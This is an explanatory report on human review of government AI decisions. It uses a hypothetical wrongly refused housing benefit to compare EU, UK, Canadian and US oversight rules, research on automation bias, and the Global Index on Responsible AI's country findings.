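# Human-in-the-loop oversight of public-sector AI: evidence of its scarcity and what it means for political responsibility

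## What it means for a person to oversee a government AI system

Human oversight of public-sector AI means that a person watches, checks and, where necessary, overrules a system that a government uses to make or prepare decisions about people. The OECD, in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed. The United States did not take part in that survey, but its federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies compile these inventories themselves and probably miss much informal use, since over 70 percent of public servants in a ten-country survey use AI. Google sponsored that survey, and ITIF (2026) publicised it.

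Much of the AI used in government does office work, such as summarising documents or answering routine enquiries. Some of it affects whether a person gets money, keeps custody of a child or goes to jail. In those cases governments usually promise that a human remains in charge, which can mean several different things.

### One refused claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has just lost her job applies for a housing benefit. The agency's software compares her form with tax records, finds earnings above the limit and recommends refusal. A caseworker opens the file, sees the recommendation and clicks "confirm", and the agency sends a refusal letter. The refusal is wrong because the earnings came from the job she no longer has.

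The caseworker formally made the decision, using what administrators call decision support, which is software that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while an official decides. A solely automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without meaningful involvement of a person. The two are hard to tell apart because it is unclear what counts as "meaningful". Spain's data protection authority, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, repeats European guidance that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output with no actual influence on the result. The legal tests have their own complications, but on that reading the woman's refusal could be solely automated in substance even if the agency's procedures manual treats it as decision support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal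 data, calls this problem "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises that where staff lean heavily on recommendations, an agency should presume that it is running an automated system and supervise it accordingly.

A second set of terms describes where the person stands relative to the "loop" of the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide each case before the system's output takes effect. The caseworker was in the loop because no letter would have gone out without her click. If the agency changed a setting so that refusals went out automatically after two days unless she stopped them, she would be on the loop, where the system acts and a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. They argue that moving from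 approval to veto is a change of kind, whereas an older scale of automation treats it as one more step. Their reason is that if the official does nothing, no decision takes effect in the first arrangement, while every decision does in the second.

The head of the housing benefit programme is further removed from individual decisions. This official sets the criteria that the software applies and reads monthly refusal totals, but never opens a file. Some writers would call this position "over the loop", but usage is unsettled. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, describes the position as strategic oversight without granular control and places it close to "on the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the term "human in command" for someone who keeps ultimate authority over a system's objectives.

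All of these labels describe a person's position, but not whether the person does anything useful there. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Humanwashing*, a title modelled on "greenwashing". They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and whether any work provides evidence of it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer needs systematic preparation and a real position from which to monitor the system and intervene. Someone who approves every case without judgment is just a component of the process. They add that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than a perfunctory one in it. The housing claim supports this up to a point. A colleague who sampled refusals every week and noticed that newly unemployed people kept failing the income test would have done more for claimants than clicking "confirm"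 did, though perhaps too late for this claimant.

Meaningful human oversight is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) applies a plain version of this standard to state staff, requiring a named person to check the facts, judge whether the output suits its purpose, and be "willing to stand behind" it. The caseworker may have had the authority to refuse the recommendation, but it is unclear whether she had the date the job ended or the time to look for it.

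Oversight also doesn't have to be one person's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and shows how a hospital might spread these tasks across several posts. A radiologist corrects a single faulty report, a safety officer looks for patterns across reports, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients. The benefits agency has the equivalent of the radiologist, but nothing in the account so far shows that it has the other two.

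### What the caseworker could have checked

How far a reviewer can look behind a recommendation depends on the software. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems into five types. The oldest run on hand-coded rules, as the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California do. If the housing software is of this type, someone can in principle read the rule and see that it takes no account of when the earnings stopped. (Whether hand-coded rules deserve the name "AI" is a matter of dispute. For a claimant it makes little difference, and the EDPS covers both.)

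In the other four types, the system draws its rules from data. Experts can still understand the rules of some of these systems. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical formula fitted to past welfare records, and an auditor can inspect the weight of each variable. Others are black boxes whose rules even specialists can't understand, so an auditor can only test how they behave. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, belong to a further group that outside companies train for general purposes and governments then adapt. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also explain its own output fluently, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the explanation may not reflect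 how the model produced the result. A caseworker who reads such an explanation may be no better informed than one who sees only a score.

The last type is the agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt assistant so that it can query state databases as it works through a citizen's request. Such a system may not produce a single recommendation for a reviewer to confirm, and the reviewer would have to supervise the process while it runs.

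### Four questions

To find out whether a person really oversees a system, one can ask four things in order:

1. Does any rule require a person to oversee it?
2. Has the agency assigned that work to a named role?
3. Does the person in that role carry it out?
4. Does the review correct the system's errors?

Each needs its own kind of evidence. Statutes and policies establish the first, and job descriptions or published registers establish the second. The third requires logs, staffing figures or direct observation of the work, and the fourth requires an independent judgment of what the right decision would have been. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, also makes these distinctions, with separate entries for documented roles, the power to override, workload limits, the recording of overrides and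 the rate at which reviewers detect errors.

A legislature can require human oversight but leave each agency to decide who will do it. A requirement also doesn't guarantee compliance. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for their "high-impact" uses of AI, but more than 85 percent of such uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The figure doesn't show that nobody was checking these uses, since an agency could employ a careful reviewer and still leave a field blank.

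Officials assigned to oversee an AI system may still lack the time, confidence or authority to do it. If the caseworker must clear 150 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each file gets three minutes, which is enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to ring a former employer. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal. As the EDPS observed in its earlier paper, officials may also hold back for fear that the system will turn out to have been right. Or they may lack the power to change anything. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no authority to alter how the algorithm was applied.

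The gap between the third question and the fourth is the easiest to overlook, because a diligent review looks like a successful one from the outside. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Although they were trained and doing the work assigned to them, their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

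Counting disagreements will not answer the fourth question. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and caseworkers reject 50 of the 1,000. Their override rate, the share of recommendations they reject, is 5 percent. If all 50 were wrong, the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officials correct) is 50 percent, and 50 errors remain. If all 50 were sound, the catch rate is zero and the agency issues 150 wrong decisions, 50 more than if caseworkers had followed every recommendation.

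The inference also fails in the other direction. An official may check files that no rule obliges her to check, so a "no" to the first question does not settle the others. Very often, the answer is unknown. If an agency publishes no override figures, the third question remains unanswered, which is different from having a log that shows nobody changed a recommendation in two years. Even the log would need careful interpretation, since a system that made no mistakes would produce the same record.

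### From the caseworker to the voter

In a democracy, political responsibility is the duty of elected and appointed office-holders to answer for public decisions and bear the consequences. The standard account of how this works comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is more specific than the everyday use of "accountable", which is often little more than praise for officials.

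The last condition separates accountability from merely supplying information. Nobody has to impose a penalty, but one must be possible, and it can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. On this account, transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A government that lists its software in an algorithm register, a public catalogue of the systems it uses, has given potential forums information they can use but has not yet answered to anyone.

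Bovens describes political accountability in a parliamentary system as a chain. Voters delegate power to parliament, parliament delegates most of it to ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants and agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. The caseworker answers to her superiors and through them to the head of the agency, the agency head to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament, in some sense, to the voters at election time. Those in the middle both receive and give accounts. The agency head is a forum when questioning staff and an actor when facing the minister. The caseworker does not normally appear before parliament. The minister takes the blame in public, and the agency deals with its own staff internally.

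If a member of parliament asks why the woman lost her benefit, the minister asks the agency head, who asks the caseworker. The caseworker can truthfully report only that the software recommended refusal and she confirmed it. Nobody weighed the claim, so she has no reasons to pass back to the minister. Parliament can still censure the minister, since consequences do not depend on a good explanation, but the minister can do very little of the explaining and justifying in Bovens's definition.

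However, people also chose the software, decided that the tax record should count as current income, and set the caseload, and those decisions need explaining too. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats the adoption of AI as delegation by policymakers and senior administrators, who decide whether and how to use it. On this view, the minister has a decision to defend even if no official ever read the file. The same work warns that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make the delegation hard to revoke.

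Finding the people behind those choices is an old difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many officials shape a policy, and they have often moved on before its faults show. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member alike, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens considers the last approach far more adequate morally. In the housing claim, it would assign rather little responsibility to the caseworker, although hers is the only name on the file. Some of the contributors may not be officials. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed who built them. A contractor answers to the agency under a contract and has no regular place in the chain of accountability that leads to parliament. Philosophers dispute whether what remains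 after responsibility is divided this way can add up to a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody had the control or knowledge needed to be fairly held responsible.

In practice the woman is more likely to go to a court or an ombudsman than to her member of parliament. Bovens counts these as forums too, with different powers. A court can hold the agency to detailed legal standards without first working out which official was at fault. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose a failing and propose a remedy but usually cannot enforce it, so they depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

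## Reading the rules: what the law requires of a human reviewer

If the woman in the housing case takes the agency to court, the result will depend heavily on which rule the judge applies, because laws that sound alike require quite different things. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases on such oversight and sorts them by the word each relies on. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Fourteen stress human "discretion", usually by saying that staff may overrule the software. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

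The counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, and ten of the fourteen in the discretion group concern American risk scores for defendants and families. Green's grouping of the documents is more useful, because each word lets an agency comply in a different way without much review.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

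The model for the first group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Losing a housing benefit surely qualifies. Regulators' guidance discounts routine confirmation by an official, but the article itself contains no test of what the official must do for a decision not to count as "solely" automated. Green argues that, read literally, such laws don't apply if a human has even a nominal role. They may therefore give agencies a reason to add someone who clicks "confirm".

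An agency can also comply without involving a human. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. In the third, which matters most to a benefits agency, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect her and leaves the legislature to choose them. The regulation's preamble mentions human intervention here too, but a preamble isn't binding in the way an article is. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, so the wording may have changed.

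A right to human intervention also helps only the people who use it. Twelve of the laws in Green's first group include this right. Green objects that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists or may not be able to wait for the outcome.

The EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that it only supplied the score and its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred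 the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the refusal counted as the decision, the EU judges reasoned, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the credit agency would have no duty to.

Governments often split the work in the same way. Suppose a contractor scores housing claims for risk of fraud, and caseworkers refuse nearly every claim above a threshold. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself could count as the decision, even though caseworkers issue the refusals. But the case concerned private credit, and the court did not specify how often a recipient must follow a score before the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A claimant would need figures, held by the agency, on how often caseworkers depart from the score. Even if she wins that point, the agency can rely on a law that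 authorises the automated decision.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. An organisation whose reviewer merely clicks to approve therefore has a much weaker defence than it had under the old wording. However, the Act doesn't specify how much time, information or authority makes involvement meaningful, and it lets a minister make regulations on which kinds of case meet the test. The Act also weakens the prohibition by permitting most solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits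 remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

### The AI Act, and when it starts to apply

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems whether or not an official takes the final decision. Its list of sensitive areas includes essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Article 14, on human oversight, expressly mentions high-risk systems that only supply information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Adding an official at the end therefore does not in itself take a system out of the high-risk class, whereas it can avoid a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means.

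Some systems also fall outside these requirements. As the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers public authorities that use AI but excludes systems used exclusively for national security. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and its preamble leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. If the housing software only executes such rules, the Act doesn't protect the claimant, although the GDPR might. A supplier can also exempt a system used in a sensitive area if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment and register the system, and it cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people.

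For systems that qualify, the Act divides the work between the "provider", usually the company that builds the system, and the "deployer", which here is the agency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and people can be aware of a bias without overcoming it. An agency could also buy software that is easy to override but employ nobody who has time to do so.

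The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes the duties of the deployer, here the agency, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when such a system helps to decide their case. These duties are more concrete than anything in the GDPR. Still, Article 26 leaves the agency free to organise its own resources, and sets no minimum time per case or minimum rate of catching errors. "Support" might include time, but only if a court or regulator interpreted it that way. The logs may also show what the system recommended without showing whether the reviewer opened the file.

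Neither article generally requires a person to approve each case. An agency could comply by having someone on the loop who watches many cases at once. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before an agency acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Yet EU or national law can lift that requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments have most reason to use the technology. When police search recorded footage, they may not take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely" on the system's output. The word "solely" also causes much trouble in the GDPR.

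For now these duties lie in the future. The original start date for most of them was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. The official text gives these dates:

| Kind of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of the area of use, such as benefits or policing | 2 December 2027 |
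| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in service before the relevant date, for use by public authorities, with no significant design change since | 2 August 2030 |

The last row covers much government software. If the housing agency installed its system in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged, it has until August 2030 to comply. The amending regulation's preamble attaches this grace period to a type and model of system, so an agency could apparently buy a new copy of an old, unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030. A government that says in late 2026 that its benefits system meets the AI Act's oversight rules is therefore either preparing for the deadline or complying voluntarily.

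One related duty has applied since February 2025, when the Act began requiring organisations to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. The 2026 amendment softened even this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Duties that rise with the stakes

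Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement in more serious decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. The upper two levels require "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human", according to the 2021 wording that Green quotes. The government has since revised the directive but kept the four levels.

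This is clearer than the European rules about when a person must decide, but vaguer about what that person must do. A caseworker who confirms every recommendation has formally made the final decision. Whether a human decision is required also depends on the questionnaire, which the department completes itself. The scoring deducts 15 percent from a system's impact score if the department reports enough safeguards. A system that scores 55 percent would ordinarily fall in the third level, which begins above 50 percent. The deduction moves it to the second level, where no human decision is necessary. That may be sensible if the safeguards work, but the department only has to report them to receive the deduction.

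The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, offer appeals, and provide human oversight suitable to the use. The memo gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements.

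"Principal basis" covers more systems than "solely", since a system can qualify even when an official signs every decision. But an agency that regards a score as one factor among many can conclude that the memo's extra duties don't apply. The agency also judges what oversight is "suitable", and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Outsiders will often struggle to check these judgments because of the incomplete inventory entries that Brookings found. The memo replaced a 2024 version that also told agencies to let people opt out of certain AI decisions in favour of a human where practicable.

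### What would make review meaningful

Data protection authorities from around the world tried to give "meaningful" some content in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored the text, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. It binds nobody, and it describes its six criteria as considerations that "may" affect whether oversight is meaningful. They are nevertheless the most usable list in any of these documents:

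- **Agency.** The overseer can act independently and without fear of repercussions.
- **Clarity of role.** The overseer knows whether the job is to assess a finished decision, to accept or reject a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among several.
- **Knowledge and expertise.** The overseer understands the subject, the system's limits and automation bias.
- **Resources.** The overseer has enough time, a reasonable workload, the relevant data and colleagues to consult, and sometimes the chance to question the person affected.
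- **Timing and effectiveness.** The review happens early enough to prevent or reduce harm.
- **Evaluation and accountability.** The organisation judges overseers on how diligently they worked, whatever the outcome of the case, and remains accountable for the decision itself.

The housing caseworker's situation does not meet the criterion for resources if she has three minutes per file. It probably does not meet the one for clarity of role either, since nobody seems to have told her whether "confirm" means "I agree" or "I have seen this". The last criterion also directly counters agencies' arguments that she is to blame, if they make them.

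The assembly added eight practical steps, covering the purpose of oversight, training, the design of the process, escalation, documentation, impact assessments, testing and the evaluation of outcomes. For testing, it suggested "secret shopping", in which an organisation slips deliberately wrong decisions into the reviewers' workload to see whether they notice. This would measure the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, which none of the binding rules described above expressly requires. The assembly also recommended alternatives, such as checking samples, where reviewing every case is impracticable, and acknowledged that oversight cannot adequately remedy a fundamentally flawed system.

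### Green's two objections

That concession comes close to what Green had argued three years earlier. Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. Laws against "solely" automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because an official already signs those decisions. Giving officials discretion to overrule the algorithm doesn't reliably help. In most of the studies Green reviews, people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make the decision worse when they overrule it. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" oversight in any of the seven documents, but drew three common elements from them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its advice. Officials can often disagree already, with disappointing results. Explanations meant to help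 reviewers understand the system can make them trust wrong advice more. Weighing the information independently is very hard, because automation bias persists even after training.

Some evidence is more favorable to human review. Green cites an evaluation in which staff using the Allegheny child welfare tool overrode many of its errors. Much of the unfavorable evidence comes from experiments and American courts. Poor average performance doesn't rule out that some agency could design a review that works, but it does undermine a policy that assumes without checking that review will succeed.

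Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. The best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only inform sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and then its flaws matter.

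The same reasoning applies to guidance that treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign of rubber-stamping. Green argues that if an agency trusts its software so little that staff must regularly overrule it, the agency should fix the software or stop using it.

Oversight can also shift blame down to the people who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and the suppliers blamed the operators. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green thinks this shift would be harmful even if reviewers did their work well, so the second objection does not depend entirely on the first. The second objection is harder to prove, though, because the examples show officials using human oversight as a defence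 but don't show how many governments would have rejected a system without it. *Loomis* comes closest to showing such a case, since the court made discretion a condition of using the tool.

The rules have improved since Green's survey, which considered the AI Act only as a 2021 proposal. Article 26 now requires authority and support for reviewers, the UK has put "meaningful" into statute, and the privacy regulators have supplied criteria and a way of testing them. These changes partly answer the complaint that nobody had defined the term, but do much less to answer the complaint about evidence. Green's survey also covered only human judgment at the moment of an individual decision, so its criticisms apply less to rules that require testing, monitoring or suspending the whole system. Green's own remedy also applies to the whole system, and would make agencies justify it publicly before they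 adopt it.

### Questions to put to any rule

1. Does the rule bind this agency and this system today, or only from a later date?
2. What triggers it ("solely" automated, "high-risk", "principal basis"), and does the agency or its supplier decide whether the system qualifies?
3. Must a person approve each case before the decision takes effect, or does the claimant have to ask for a review afterwards?
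4. Does it specify the reviewer's authority, information and time, or leave them to the agency?
5. Who can grant an exception, and must they publish it?
6. Must anyone test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, and what happens if they don't?

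## Comparing countries: what the Global Index on Responsible AI found

The European, British, Canadian and American rules come from rich countries with large bureaucracies, so they are weak evidence of how common such rules are elsewhere. The largest attempt to count them across countries is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, has published twice. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the first edition, compared 138 countries on 19 topics, including "Human Oversight and Determination". Neither this report nor the press release for the 2026 edition gives the number of governments that require a person to supervise their AI. Both give many other figures, but these are less directly relevant to human oversight than they seem.

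### How researchers scored a country

The centre worked with 138 researchers based in the countries concerned. They answered 1,862 survey questions, 98 on each topic, covering November 2021 to November 2023, and a separate team reviewed the answers. The centre picked the countries without government involvement. It based its choice on where it could hire qualified researchers and where it already had partner institutions, as Adams and colleagues explain in *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable 2024*, the Spanish version of the report.

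For each topic, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which they call pillars. The first is government frameworks, which are national or federal laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines that address AI in relation to the topic. The second is government actions, such as putting a framework into effect or running a programme without one. The third is non-state work by universities, companies and civil society groups. For human oversight, a law requiring review of automated benefit refusals would presumably count as a framework, a ministry's training course for reviewers as an action, and a university project on automation bias as non-state work.

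Adams and colleagues scored each topic from 0 to 100 on each pillar and averaged the topics to get three pillar scores. They adjusted these scores with a coefficient for each country, then weighted and summed them. The coefficient comes from World Bank and Freedom House ratings of factors such as the rule of law, control of corruption and freedom of expression. If the coefficient is a simple multiplier, a country that averages 60 on frameworks and has a coefficient of 0.5 would have its frameworks score reduced to 30.

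The adjustment rests on a reasonable guess that a law has less effect where courts are weak. But two countries with identical AI policies can then get different scores for reasons unrelated to AI. A well-governed state can still run a bad system. The United Kingdom came seventh in the second edition, even though Ofqual had standardised school grades by algorithm in 2020.

Countries with similar totals can also be in very different situations. Japan and Slovenia had similar totals in the first edition, but Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did well on frameworks and much worse on actions. Readers who want to know whether a country has rules on AI, or whether its government acts on them, need the pillar scores.

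### Counting frameworks in 2024

Adams and colleagues reported three counts that matter to a person on the wrong end of a government decision:

| Framework covering | Countries | Share of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of an AI system's impact | 43 | 31% |
| Redress and remedy for harm from AI | 35 | 25% |
| Public procurement of AI | 24 | 17% |

In the housing case, an impact assessment might have shown that the software treated past earnings as current income. A redress framework might have given the woman a way to get the refusal corrected. Procurement rules might have required the supplier to test the software for this kind of error before the agency bought it. None of these measures is human oversight, although each would make a reviewer's job easier or catch some of what the reviewer missed.

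The counts probably overstate how much protection people had, because a framework need not be binding. Of the 33 frameworks on workers' rights that Adams and colleagues counted, 7 were enforceable laws and 26 were strategies, policies or guidelines. In most of the countries surveyed, a national AI strategy was the main or only framework addressing AI. The report presents Brazil as a good example on impact assessments because its strategy stressed their importance and its legislature was discussing a bill that would cover them.

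In other ways, the counts may understate protection. A country without an AI-specific redress framework may still have administrative courts that would hear the woman's appeal. The index also covers only national and federal frameworks, so it leaves out state, county and city rules. Allegheny County's child welfare tool and New York City's chatbot, for example, belong to local governments. Some governments also had little AI to regulate, and Adams and colleagues note that AI governance should be expected to be a low priority where adoption is low.

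Scores were low nearly everywhere. Two thirds of countries got 25 points or fewer out of 100, and another quarter got between 25 and 50. Georgia ranked 60th with 17.83 points, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024), so a country could miss more than four fifths of the available points and still finish in the top half. A country's rank in this index is therefore not very informative without its score.

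### The missing number on human oversight

The closest the 2024 report comes to a result on human oversight is a chart showing the spread of countries' scores on each of 19 topics. The topics seem to be ordered from highest to lowest score, since international cooperation, which Adams and colleagues name as the best-scoring topic, comes first, and gender equality, one of the worst, comes near the end. Human oversight is sixth, after international cooperation, data protection, national AI policy, accountability and transparency, but well ahead of impact assessments, redress and procurement.

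If that reading of the chart is right, human oversight was a relatively popular topic. It outscored impact assessments, but that doesn't mean more than 43 countries had a framework on it. A topic's score may also reflect government actions and non-state work, so human oversight could score well because universities study it. Sixth place doesn't imply a high score either, because most countries have so few points in the index.

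The report describes two measures on human involvement in some detail. Croatia amended its labour law in 2022 to regulate algorithmic decisions at work, and the new chapter on digital platforms includes a principle of human-in-the-loop decision-making. In the Philippines, a bill would have let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, and would have guaranteed prompt human intervention when a system failed. Both are useful examples of rules a government can draft. But the Philippine text was only a proposal, and the Croatian chapter covers people who work for platforms, while the housing claimant was dealing with a public agency.

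*Unpacking AI’s Human Rights Challenges* lists eight briefs that the centre later published on the human rights part of the first edition. Their titles cover subjects such as gender, the rule of law, economic development and linguistic diversity, but not human oversight. The centre also offers its country-level data free online, where readers can look for the evidence behind a country's score on human oversight.

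The press release for the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives no figure for human oversight either. The word "oversight" appears often, but mostly refers to institutions that supervise AI, such as regulators. A country can have an active regulator and no competent person reviewing benefit refusals, or the reverse. Anyone citing the index as evidence about humans in the loop therefore needs to know which kind of oversight a figure measures.

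### What the second edition added

The centre released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria reported. It covers 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The centre had reorganised the index in the meantime:

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of topics | Human rights; governance; capacities | Public service delivery; ethics and sustainability; inclusion and diversity; labour and skills; trust and safety |
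| What the score combines | Government frameworks; government actions; non-state work | AI policy and its implementation; civil society engagement; enabling conditions |

Of the five new groups, the one on AI in public service delivery scored lowest. It covers systems that affect access to welfare, housing, health care and education, as well as policing and migration. The low score reflects how governments manage AI in these services, and doesn't show that the systems make more mistakes than AI used elsewhere.

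Within that group, the weakest indicator of the whole index was public disclosure of government algorithms, which only 18 percent of countries, about 24, require. The strongest indicator was transparency and explainability of AI, on which 58 percent of countries, about 78, have some framework. The Global Center on AI Governance concludes that governments are regulating transparency but not disclosing their own use of AI. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because a general statement in favour of explainable AI is much easier to adopt than a duty to list every system. Even so, in at least about 54 countries, the government has endorsed transparency in AI without requiring itself to disclose which AI it uses.

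Of the 215 recent frameworks the centre examined, 164 are not legally binding. Countries in the Global South account for two thirds of the new cases in which a country's frameworks cover a topic, but 78 percent of their framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

The researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. This should count as a minimum, because evidence of misuse tends to come out where journalists, courts and campaigners can look for it, and a country missing from the list may have hidden its misuse. The figure also doesn't measure missing human oversight. The centre's leading example of misuse is surveillance, which an official can direct with full attention, authority and time, and in such a case human involvement makes the abuse possible.

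### Evidence of implementation

The most important change concerns what happens after a government adopts a framework. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the first edition did not measure how far governments and companies were designing and adopting AI systems in line with responsible AI standards. It also did not measure the frameworks' quality or performance, and used government actions and World Bank and Freedom House ratings as substitutes. A country could therefore score well on human oversight in 2024 even if no reviewer there ever corrected a decision.

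For the second edition, researchers checked more systematically whether governments had acted on their commitments, looking for institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets, consultations and other concrete steps. They found such evidence in 55 percent of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45 percent of cases in the Global South. A "case" appears to be one topic in one country. For example, 24 of the 55 countries with frameworks on gender show evidence of implementation, as do 27 of the 55 with frameworks on children's rights.

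This is an improvement because it separates governments that only published a strategy from those that then took steps to implement it. But the evidence still covers only how the government is organised, not individual decisions. Suppose the housing claimant's government adopts a policy that a person must review every automated refusal, creates an office to supervise the policy, and funds it. A researcher can correctly record both a framework and its implementation, even if the caseworker still has three minutes per file.

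The remaining 45 percent are hard to interpret because researchers found no evidence of implementation, which could mean that the government did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that the researcher missed the evidence. The centre's press release doesn't always distinguish between these possibilities. For Africa, it says that only 20.45 percent of frameworks on ethics and sustainability "are implemented", which is a stronger claim than saying that researchers found evidence of implementation for 20.45 percent. The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the data allow, since all five groups of topics together contain just 170 African cases.

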